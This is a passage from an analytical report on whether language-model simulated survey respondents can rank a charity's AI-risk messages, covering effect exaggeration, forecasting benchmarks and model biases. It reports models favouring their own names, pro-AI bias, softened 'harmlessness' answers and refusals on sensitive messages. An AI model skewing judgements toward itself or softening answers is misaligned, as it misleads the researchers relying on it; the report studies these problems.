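Developers can also train models for this task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies that their strongest model hadn't been trained on, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. But a closer match to the distribution doesn't guarantee better predictions of effects, for the reasons Model C illustrated in the first section.

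### Effects twice too large

Bickley estimates that Ashokkumar and colleagues' predictions exaggerate effects by about a factor of two. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.

The exaggeration matters when the charity plans a test on real people. If it expected a 6-point effect when the true effect was 3, it would recruit about 270 people per group instead of 1,090, and would have only a 29% chance of detecting the effect. If it also took the standard deviation of answers from the simulation, using 15 points instead of 25, it would recruit 98 people per group and have a 13% chance.

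Simulated respondents may exaggerate a message's effect because they react too uniformly. In the AI Impacts poll, about two thirds of people gave the same answer before and after reading an argument. If a message moves a third of people by 3 points and leaves the rest unchanged, its average effect is 1 point. A model that predicts a 3-point shift for every persona is correct for the people who react, but its average effect is three times the true average.

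Halving every prediction would roughly correct the average exaggeration, but the charity should trust the differences between messages even less. Suppose the predictions for its twenty messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, while the true effects have a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of how far a message really is from the average is:

expected difference = correlation × (true standard deviation ÷ predicted standard deviation) × predicted difference

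If the model predicts that message 7 will beat the average by 4 points, the charity should expect it to win by 1.7 points at a correlation of 0.85, but by only 0.8 at a correlation of 0.4, because more of the predicted difference is error when the correlation is weaker.

### Predictions for particular groups

GPT-4 did well across demographic groups in Ashokkumar and colleagues' test, but Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Several studies found that models misjudge Republicans' opinions more than Democrats'. These findings could be compatible because if a model consistently places Republicans too far to the right, the error cancels when it predicts how far a message moves them. GPT-4 may have looked more accurate for white participants because they are usually the largest racial group in a US survey. Chance therefore distorts their measured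 effects least, which would make any forecaster look more accurate for them.

A model that is accurate within each group may still be unable to tell which message suits which group. To do that, it has to predict interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message works on Democrats but not on Republicans. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to establish in human experiments, so some of those GPT-4 failed to reproduce may not have been real. Still, the charity has better grounds for using a model to choose one message for everybody than for using it to choose separate messages for men and women.

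### Twenty messages on one subject

The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and part of GPT-4's task was to predict how effects differed between them. People may change their minds easily about an obscure regulation and hardly at all about abortion. A model that predicts this difference will get a good overall correlation even if it can't predict which of two messages about the regulation is more persuasive.

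Suppose the average effect varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the effects of messages on the same subject vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a model predicted each subject's average perfectly but gave every message on a subject the same score, its predictions would have an overall correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. It would still be useless to the charity because it couldn't distinguish between messages on the same subject. GPT-4 was presumably better than that, but we can't establish this from the overall correlation alone.

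Megastudies are a more relevant test. These large experiments compare many interventions with the same aim, such as different ways to encourage vaccination. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies. The predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main set of experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

Some of that drop probably reflects errors in the human results. When the true differences between messages are small, chance can easily change the order in which they finish. Suppose again that the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, and that n people read each message. The correlation between measured and true effects is then:

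correlation = √(1 ÷ (1 + 25² ÷ n))

With 1,090 people per message, even a model that knew the true effects would have a correlation of only 0.80 with the experiment's results. A model that scored 0.40 against those results would have a correlation of 0.50 with the true effects. The charity needs the correlation with the true effects, since it wants the message that really works best, not the one that happened to do best in a particular sample.

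Models have also correctly ranked effects within one topic when the order was fairly easy to guess. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) gave five models short descriptions of families that 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated. The models broadly reproduced the direction and order of the effects, with higher ratings for families who communicated better, had more respect in the community or earned more. Most people could probably have predicted that too. Predicting whether a message about cloned voices will persuade more people than one about lost jobs is much harder.

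### What a prediction is worth

Suppose the true effects of the charity's twenty messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best message will beat the average by about 1.87 points. If the charity picks the message with the highest predicted effect, it can expect to beat the average by 1.87 points multiplied by the correlation between predicted and true effects.

The last column of the table shows how many real people the charity would have to survey to choose equally well. It uses the formula above, scaled up to twenty messages, and leaves out a control group because the charity doesn't need one just to rank the messages.

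| Correlation with true effects | Gain over an average message | People needed to choose as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 points | 130 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 points | 520 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 points | 2,400 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 points | 7,000 |
| 0.85 | 1.59 points | 32,500 |

If the correlation of 0.85 held among messages on one subject, a simulation would choose slightly better than the charity's $229,000 test of 22,900 people, which would gain about 1.49 points. It probably doesn't hold, but even mediocre predictions are valuable because small differences between messages are so expensive to measure. A correlation of 0.4 would be as useful as a survey of 2,400 people, which would cost about $24,000 at $10,000 per thousand people, while the simulation would cost very little.

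The gains depend on how much the messages truly differ in persuasiveness. For the campaign advertisements that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points in 2018 and 0.4 in the 2020 presidential race. If the charity's messages differed as little as the 2020 advertisements, predictions with a correlation of 0.4 would gain it only 0.3 points. In that case, the best message wouldn't be much better than the worst, and the charity might do more good by writing very different ones.

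Suppose the charity uses the predictions only to narrow its twenty drafts to five. At a correlation of 0.85, those five will include the best draft about nine times in ten. At 0.4, they will include it just over half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random selection. The charity would often discard its best message at 0.4, although the five it kept would still be better than average.

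A human test with a control group also shows whether the messages work at all, an advantage the table leaves out. A simulation could rank twenty messages correctly even if all of them made people less worried.

The ability to rank messages is just as useful to people with worse aims. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing collection. A company that wanted the public to stop worrying about AI could use a simulated audience the same way as the charity.

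### The human alternative

A charity that can't afford a large test would normally let its staff choose, so a model only has to beat their judgement. Broockman and colleagues found in a 2024 *PNAS* paper that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public. If the staff's predictions had a correlation of 0.1 with the messages' true effects, their favourite message would be only 0.19 points better than one chosen at random.

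Groups of forecasters can do much better, at least in some experiments. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive one another. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effects. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89, but GPT-3.5's had a correlation of only 0.07, which is little better than guessing.

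The experts' success and the practitioners' failure are compatible. The practitioners had to distinguish between political messages, whose effects are often small and similar. The effects in the experts' experiment may have been larger and more varied, which would make them easier to rank. Lippert and colleagues also combined the forecasts, which cancels out many individual mistakes. If 25 forecasters each had a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and their mistakes were unrelated, their average forecast would have a correlation of about 0.7. In practice, the gain is smaller because people in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, and it is smaller still when colleagues discuss the messages before voting.

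Pooled forecasts were therefore a demanding benchmark for GPT-4 when Ashokkumar and colleagues compared the two. Few charities could ask a hundred experts about every set of drafts. Those that can find some forecasters should combine their predictions with the model's, since the combination was more accurate than either alone.

People also overestimate how well messages work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted how seven messages would affect attitudes to masks, intentions and behaviour among Democrats and Republicans. Their predictions correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners did better than the public, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had. Predictions were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages had no effect on them. Forecasters may find it hard to believe that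 a well-written message will have no effect.

### Messages people prefer and messages that work

It is tempting to ask a simulated audience directly which message is more persuasive. Das, Bearfield and Mueller (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging*, did this with 153 messages asking people to wear masks and keep their distance during the COVID pandemic. They built the messages from three parts:

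- a core appeal in 17 versions, from a simple request to a list of three local risk factors with national averages for comparison;
- nothing, or a sentence about a similar county nearby or elsewhere in the US;
- nothing, or a story about a county that had followed the rules and done well, or ignored them and done badly.

Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five types of people, from someone who "vehemently opposes" health mandates to someone who fully complies. In each of 4,250 pairs of messages, the model picked the one its character would find more persuasive. The researchers then used conjoint analysis, which estimates from many such choices how much each part of a message adds to its appeal. They ran the same study with 2,040 people, who first chose the type that described them best.

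The people and the models preferred the same message features. All five types liked the most detailed list of risk factors and preferred success stories to failures. The sentence about other counties mattered little. Das and colleagues describe the correlations between human and simulated preferences as very strong. They put the cost for 400 people of one type at $1,200 with real participants and $15.48 with GPT-4.

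This test was easier than it looks because the 153 messages were combinations of only 23 parts, and most versions of the core appeal repeated the simplest one with added detail. A program that always chose the version with the most statistics would presumably have matched people's preferences well too. The findings on the most hostile group are also inconsistent. According to the results section, these people strongly preferred the most detailed version, but according to the summary, they preferred minimal information. Das and colleagues also simulated reactions to messages about voting, but they checked only the COVID messages against people.

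More importantly, neither the study nor Seismic's ranking of AI messages measured whether any message changed anyone's mind. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites Broockman and colleagues' work, among others, for the claim that perceived effectiveness is rarely correlated with actual effectiveness. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* instead describes the two as often positively associated, but also warns that people can like a message more without changing their attitudes.

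Experiments from early in the pandemic show how this can mislead a campaign. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate many short messages, and people rated several significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of four messages or none. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health advice, but across three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity had looked promising, but its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers retested it about two weeks later.

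The ratings therefore helped find messages that worked, but none that worked better than the obvious one. The charity should include its usual message in any test, human or simulated, because a new message is only useful if it works better. It should also ask simulated respondents how worried they are with and without each message, rather than which message is most persuasive, following Ashokkumar and colleagues' method.

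### From answers to actions

The charity ultimately wants people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Even a real change in people's survey answers may not lead them to do so.

A message's effect on people's attitudes fades. In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, people watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition. Their support for such policies rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards, but the effect had shrunk to 0.20 points after five weeks. If some messages fade faster than others, a different message may be the most persuasive a month later. People also have to notice a message before it can persuade them, and paid participants in an experiment have little choice but to notice it. A sober message might do best in a survey but lose to a frightening one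 on social media because fewer people stop to read it.

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that most tests of simulated respondents do not account for the gap between what people say and what they do. People overstate what they would pay for things, and their reports of environmentally friendly behaviour only moderately match what they do. The gap tends to widen when an action takes time or money. A model that predicted survey answers perfectly would reproduce these overstatements.

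Asking the model about behaviour instead may not help. Kutzner and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents almost always shared what they believed, whereas belief and sharing were only moderately related among people. Simulated respondents who became more worried about AI might therefore all sign the charity's petition, even though most real people who became more worried would not. Kutzner and colleagues know of no test that compares simulated respondents with people's behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games. Four of the seven authors work for Artificial Societies, which has an interest in simulation, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

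*The AI interviewer* describes a project in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. That is encouraging, but its significance depends on how accurate a simple rule would have been. If 70% of the treatments had worked, for example, always predicting success would have been 70% accurate.

The charity can measure behaviour by putting a real petition at the end of its survey and counting signatures, but this takes even more people than measuring worry. If 5% of the control group signed and a message raised this to 6%, the charity would need about 8,100 people per group to detect the difference, or about 171,000 in total to test all twenty messages against a control. Testing only two messages against a control would take about 24,000.

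## Is the simulation less reliable when the subject is AI itself?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how people and simulated respondents react to the same AI risk messages. An advocacy group or a simulation company may have made the comparison privately, but the charity can't see those results. Its best evidence is therefore about other subjects, mainly the 70 experiments whose results GPT-4 predicted well, and it has to judge whether that success would carry over to messages about AI.

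Researchers have compared simulated and human attitudes to AI, and have tested messages about AI on people, but in separate studies. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues made the comparison in Europe without testing any messages. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about AI, and Hou and colleagues gave people longer packets about its risks. Showing the same texts to simulated respondents would cost very little, because the human results already exist.

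The packets would make an especially good test because the "Doomsday" packet changed readers' views, while describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. A model that exaggerates effects might predict the first result but not the second. Predicting both would still be only modest evidence that a model can rank the charity's twenty drafts, because these experiments compared only a few kinds of text, and random guessing would put three kinds of headline in the right order one time in six.

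### Do models favour AI?

Language models that simulate an audience for AI warnings are themselves AI, so their answers might be biased in AI's favour. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) looked for this bias in 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models answered without personas.

Trabelsi and colleagues began with 100 requests for top-five lists, such as the best investments or fields of study. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. They don't count this as bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, and recommending it may be good advice in 2026. The requests also asked for the best options at the moment, and other researchers have found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

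The other two tests had correct answers. For the first, the researchers took 2,004 jobs from US Department of Labor records and matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state and industry. The models overestimated standard pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped only the job titles in 495 matched pairs. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models exaggerated the AI premium by about 7% (1.102 ÷ 1.027 = 1.073).

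In the last test, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials programmes had awarded. They overestimated the number for AI programmes by 28% relative to similar programmes in other areas of computing. The size of this error is uncertain (plausibly 13% to 46%), but all 11 models erred in AI's favour on both salaries and credentials.

These results show that models overrate AI's commercial success, but not that they underrate its dangers. Someone who thinks AI is taking over the economy might worry more about losing their job, so the same bias could make simulated respondents too frightened as easily as too enthusiastic. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Bojic and colleagues (2025), in which language models showed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans in every area.

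Models can also favour themselves over other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model received a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and wrote one of two AI names next to each. The table shows how often GPT-4o paired its own name with a good word or the rival's name with a bad one. Random choice would give 50%.

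| | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| On the ChatGPT website | 90% | 98% |
| Through the API, with no identity | 51% | 53% |
| Through the API, as "ChatGPT" | 91% | 94% |
| Through the API, as the rival model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Most researchers run simulations through the API, the connection that lets other programs send prompts to a model. The website adds hidden instructions that apparently include the model's name. Without that name, GPT-4o showed no preference, and when given a rival's name instead, it preferred the rival. The same happened with "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had made up.

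### Does the bias survive a persona prompt?

If a model's preferences follow whatever identity the prompt gives it, a prompt that begins "You are a 47-year-old man living in Ohio" might remove any bias toward AI. That would help the charity, but the identities in Lehr and colleagues' main experiments were all AI models, and nobody knows whether a human identity works the same way.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the bias they measured could come from a model's identity as an AI assistant or from training data full of enthusiasm about AI. In the second case, a persona prompt might not help, because the model would use the same enthusiastic text to work out what an electrician in Ohio thinks. A researcher could test this by having personas estimate salaries for jobs with and without AI in the title. Real electricians might overestimate AI salaries too, so the test would also need human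 participants.

Even if the bias survives, it won't affect the ranking of messages if it shifts the response to each one equally, but it could when a message names a company. In another of Lehr and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. It gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61 when it was named ChatGPT, but 4.57 and 5.12 when it was named Gemini.

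Some of the charity's drafts might quote Sam Altman or describe the Hugging Face incident, which involved an OpenAI model. A simulated audience running on GPT could react to these drafts differently from one running on Claude. The charity could check this by testing the drafts on models from several companies, through the API and without mentioning the model's own name. Telling the models to be neutral probably wouldn't be enough. When Lehr and colleagues told models to be "neutral and unbiased", they still favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 64.9% of the time, down from 65.6%.

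### Events after the training cut-off

A model's training cut-off is the date after which it has seen no text. A cut-off before a survey's results were published is useful for checking a simulation of that survey, because the model can't have copied the answers. Takahashi and Park (2026), in *Generative AI for surveys on payment apps*, used a version of GPT-4o with a cut-off of October 2023 to simulate a Dutch survey whose results came out that November. But a charity that wants to know what people think now needs a model with a recent cut-off, and a model suitable for the check may be too old for this.

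Opinion on AI is hard to extrapolate because in 2026 it shifted quickly on data centres but hardly at all on whether AI will harm the country. AI news also prompts survey questions that have never been asked before. The web page *synthetic respondents* summarises a 2024 study by Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned a model on the General Social Survey. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 on questions in its training data and 0.73 on questions outside it. Verasight's digital twins also did worse on newer or lower-profile questions.

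Putting recent news in the prompt, the obvious remedy, hasn't worked well so far, at least on other subjects. Live news didn't improve Verasight's simulation, and a shared news summary made the answers too similar.

One difficulty is that predicting a message's effect requires information about who has already heard the news, as well as what happened. Suppose an AI incident raises worry from 55 to 65 among people who hear about it, but only 30% have heard, and one of the charity's drafts describes the incident. Even if the model predicts everyone's reaction to the news perfectly, it can get the draft's effect badly wrong if it overestimates or underestimates how many people have already heard.

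| | No message | After the draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 58 | 65 | 7 |
| Simulation without the news | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Simulation with the news in every prompt | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Simulation with the news in 30% of prompts | 58 | 65 | 7 |

If every prompt includes the news, every simulated respondent already knows the story, so the draft looks useless. A weaker draft about an unrelated danger would beat it. This mistake is realistic because most people in Engagious' focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident.

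To get the last row right, the charity would have to ask real people whether they had heard the story. One survey question and a few hundred answers would be enough for a rough figure. The charity should probably also ask about age and politics, because people who follow AI news may react differently from people who don't.

Changing public opinion is a better-supported reason for caution than the models' possible bias towards AI. Surveys have measured rapid changes in opinion on some AI questions, but nobody has shown that simulated respondents view AI more favourably than the people they represent.

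### Refusals and softened answers

Developers train models to handle dangerous and distressing subjects carefully. A model shown a warning about human extinction could therefore refuse to answer, or give a milder answer than a real person would.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites work by Perez and Vasquez, who examined both accuracy and refusals when models simulated attitudes to suicide prevention. Suicide could come up in the charity's own test, because a message about AI and children might mention the teenage suicides that Seismic's focus groups discussed. A model might then refuse to respond because of the suicides, whatever its training on AI risk.

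Refusals distort the results most when they depend on what the answer would have been. Suppose everyone in the control group rates their worry at 55. After a message about extinction, 20% of the personas would answer 95 and the rest would still answer 55, so the average would be 63, an effect of 8 points. If the model refuses to answer for half of the alarmed personas, the average of the remaining answers is 59.4, and the effect shrinks to 4.4 points. A milder message that caused no refusals could then appear more effective.

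Repeating the request until the model gives a number doesn't necessarily solve this. The results will be complete, but the model may have complied by giving a more moderate answer. The charity should count the refusals for each message before retrying any requests. If one message produces many more refusals than the others, its score isn't comparable with theirs.

Softened answers are harder to detect because they look like any other answer. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues, who simulated the opinions of whole groups. The results were close to real opinion on many questions but least accurate on socially sensitive ones, where the models shifted towards socially desirable answers. Sun and colleagues called this "harmlessness bias".

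The socially desirable answer about AI risk isn't obvious. Being somewhat concerned is probably safer than being terrified or calling the subject nonsense, so social desirability bias could reduce the number of simulated respondents at both ends of the scale. But training a model to take risks seriously might also raise the average level of concern, because the model could attribute that attitude to everyone it plays.

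### Simulated attitudes to other technologies

In the payment app study, the simulated respondents were more cautious than the real ones. Takahashi and Park used GPT-4o to simulate 10,000 Dutch respondents whose ages and use of payment apps matched a survey of 2,465 people. The questions included how likely various misuses of personal data were and how threatening they would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average risk score was 3.97 in the simulation and 3.41 in the survey. The simulated respondents also rated the apps' benefits slightly lower, at 3.07 compared with 3.25 in the survey.

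The simulation included almost no relaxed people. Its lowest risk score was 2.71, while some real people scored 1. Based on three questions about companies and privacy laws, 8.4% of survey responses counted as "privacy unconcerned", compared with only 4 of the 10,000 simulated respondents (0.04%).

The cause of this caution isn't clear. When the researchers moved the simulated respondents from the Netherlands to the United States, a large share were still very concerned about privacy. In the prompt, the researchers asked for "various perspectives on the benefits and risks" of the apps, which may have drawn attention to risks that people wouldn't otherwise have considered.

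The model did reproduce some relationships that the prompt didn't mention. Simulated app users saw more benefits and fewer risks than non-users, as real users did, but the difference was too consistent. All of the simulated users rated the benefits above the overall median, compared with 72% of real users.

Adding each persona's general attitude to privacy created a different problem, because that attitude largely outweighed whether the persona used the apps. The share of simulated users who saw high risks and low benefits rose to 28.5%, compared with 10% of real users. The charity could have the same problem if it described a persona as distrustful of technology but also as a daily user of ChatGPT. Many real people are both, but the model may give one description far more weight than the other.

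Other studies of attitudes to technology found errors in the opposite direction. The digital twins at Columbia were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they simulated.

| Study | Subject | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and Park | Risks of payment apps | GPT-4o | Too worried |
| D'Ecclesiis and colleagues | Effects of AI at work | Grok 4.1 Fast | Too negative |
| Peng and colleagues | Hiring algorithms | GPT-4.1 | Too accepting |
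| Bojic and colleagues | Artificial general intelligence | Several models | Too positive |

These studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the subject or the model determines the direction of the error. They do show that the charity can't correct the error just by assuming that every model's answers are too favorable toward technology and adding a few points to the simulated worry scores.

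### Hurricanes and climate change

AI risk also resembles other dangers that people have to judge before they happen. Wang, Guo and McCarty studied how people in Florida prepared for Hurricane Milton in 2024. They took survey answers from 946 people, hid some of the answers given by 189 respondents, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps using each person's demographics. They hid answers in four patterns, including at random and mostly among poorer and minority respondents.

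On the hurricane questions, the model's answers were too high on average in all four patterns, by 0.43 to 0.87 points on a five-point scale. The questions covered when people started preparing, how stressed they were and how much the storm disrupted their lives, so answers that were too high don't necessarily overstate people's alarm.

When the researchers included five real people's answers in the prompt as examples, the average error disappeared in one of the patterns, but only because two opposite errors cancelled out. The model's answers were still 0.34 points too high for most people and 0.41 too low for those with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income and a health problem.

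The model was also somewhat less accurate about hurricane preparation than about daily routines. Wang and colleagues explain that a person's routine depends largely on their job and family, whereas preparation also depends on their past experience and how threatened they feel. Worry about AI is probably more like hurricane preparation in this respect.

Climate change is closer to AI risk as a communication problem, because campaigners have to persuade people who disagree about politics and about whether to trust experts. *The Qualitative Laboratory* (Draelants, 2026) showed four simulated Americans different arguments for banning the sale of new petrol cars by 2035. Gemini 1.5 Flash played the personas, which had detailed backgrounds and included Frank, a conservative craftsman in rural Texas, and Kevin, a cynical factory worker in Ohio.

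The style of the questions changed the answers. When Draelants asked Kevin for a structured assessment of a message, Kevin sounded like an analyst and called the message "a technocrat's discourse". When Draelants asked more casually whether it sounded credible "to a guy like you", Kevin complained that rich people wanted the poor to make all the effort. Draelants considers the second answer more authentic. It does sound more like a factory worker, but the prompt may have led the model to produce a resentful answer by alluding to Kevin's class. Only interviews with real factory workers could show which answer is more typical.

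Frank, a simulated conservative, rejected the argument that the ban would improve national security. Draelants found this counter-intuitive for a conservative and treats it as a hypothesis to test on people. The charity should do the same with any similar result about AI. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups brought up competition with China themselves, so if the charity dropped its national security message because Frank disliked it, it might lose a message that real conservatives care about.

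## What do these errors show about how models represent human views?

A language model can contain fairly accurate information about a population and still express it badly when it answers as one person at a time. That would help explain why simulated respondents agree with one another too much, but not why their average answer is often wrong or why models do worse on some groups than others. The errors probably have several causes.

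### Answers without a persona

Some early studies asked models survey questions without telling them whom to play. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. They scored agreement by how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match a group's, with 1 for a perfect match. On a question with four options, a model that always chose the second would score 0.67 against a group that always chose the first, because the two answers are one step apart out of a possible three.

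Their best-known finding is that training on human feedback shifted models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares davinci, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI also trained on people's ratings of its answers.

| Agreement with | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
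| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal people | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The later model agreed less with every group, but its agreement with liberals fell the least, so it ended up closest to them. It also tended to give one dominant view, for example by giving Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Telling the models to answer as members of a group improved agreement only modestly.

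Some of these patterns may have had little to do with opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. All the models substantially favoured or avoided the letter "A", whatever it stood for. Depending on the order of the options "male" and "female", GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

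When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without feedback training split their answers almost evenly on every question, even on whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers to 19 of the 25 questions were closer to an even split than to the census.

A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to match whichever group is most divided. If one group splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10, the model matches the first group perfectly without containing any information about it. In the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers among income, political and religious groups, respectively. Models without feedback training also seemed to represent these groups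 best.

Census questions are an odd test for a model without a persona, because it has no sex or income. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys and 2,300 from international ones.

Part of the problem was reading answers off the probabilities the model gave to each option's letter. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten models, this time with personas. It changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how consistent the answers were, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among the largest models, consistency was 0.27 with letter probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the permitted answers. The early results are therefore weak evidence of how much option order would affect a present-day simulated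 audience.

The idea that models reflect the views of a particular social group has also been challenged. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that models have a strong bias on each topic, but that the bias varies randomly from one topic to the next. On this view, critics were right to distrust simulated respondents, but probably for the wrong reason. Santurkar and colleagues had already noticed that generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

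"Randomly" may be too strong. In the European study by Suchecki and Florès, which did use personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini erred in the same direction on 12 of 15 questions. Their simulated respondents were more interested in politics than real people, more worried about climate change, more supportive of redistribution and less religious. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would match this often only about 2% of the time, but several questions overlap, which makes the agreement less surprising.

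Even so, the errors don't match the views of any obvious group. Gemini's simulated respondents were more willing than real people to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, but less likely to think that immigrants make the country a better place. The charity therefore can't use a model's errors about opinion on climate change to predict its errors about opinion on AI.

### Learning from what people write

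One explanation for wrong answers is that models learn what people write about a group, which may differ from what its members would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models often sound like outsiders imitating a group, which fits this explanation.

Base models, which have learned only from text, provide further evidence because later training can't have caused their errors. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, gave models personas based on 1,322 real survey participants and had the models list four words to describe supporters of each US party. The base models' descriptions were more negative than the participants' own. That would make sense if political writing on the internet is more hostile than the average voter. The versions with further training were too positive.

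Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, examined training text to find out why simulated respondents relied so heavily on trust in science when judging false claims. Makers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so the researchers searched that of an open model and found 187 passages linking misinformation to people's characteristics. One was an announcement for a science theatre project, which described distrustful people from the viewpoint of someone who wants to change their minds, saying that the gap in knowledge between scientists and the public leads to distrust and disinformation.

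The search can't prove that such passages caused the errors. But the charity should expect a similar problem on the topic of AI, because journalists, economists and campaigners have probably written much of the available text about what warehouse workers think of it.

A model may also learn from textbooks how people ought to answer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave digital twins a vaccine problem that tests whether people would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did across the five models with reported figures. The models may have learned the recommended answer from text, or later training may have rewarded them for giving it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

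### Training on preferred answers

A base model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. If 60% of writers in some context say they are worried about AI and 40% say they aren't, the model predicts best by giving those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training heavily penalizes the model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, which pushes it to keep minority views.

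Developers then train the model to give answers that people prefer. In a common method, the model writes several answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term in the calculation discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result for any two answers is:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ strength of the restraint)

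Suppose the original odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in score is twice the strength of the restraint. The new odds are 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the 60–40 split becomes 92–8. This can happen when raters like the less popular answer only somewhat less, even if they don't object to it.

In practice, the range of answers can be even narrower. Training scores only what the model writes, so its score drops little if it never gives the second answer. Raters seldom judge replies to survey questions, but the model's tendency to settle on one good answer seems to carry over to those replies.

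*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other subjects. A model scores 100 if it matches the distribution of human answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than an even split across the answer options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its errors were on average 59% as large as those of an even split.

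The researchers also compared 13 base models with versions that had received further training. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as people became more divided, and on the most divisive questions the trained versions did worse than the base models. The two versions scored the same when human answers had a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means that everybody agrees and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 76% to 24%.

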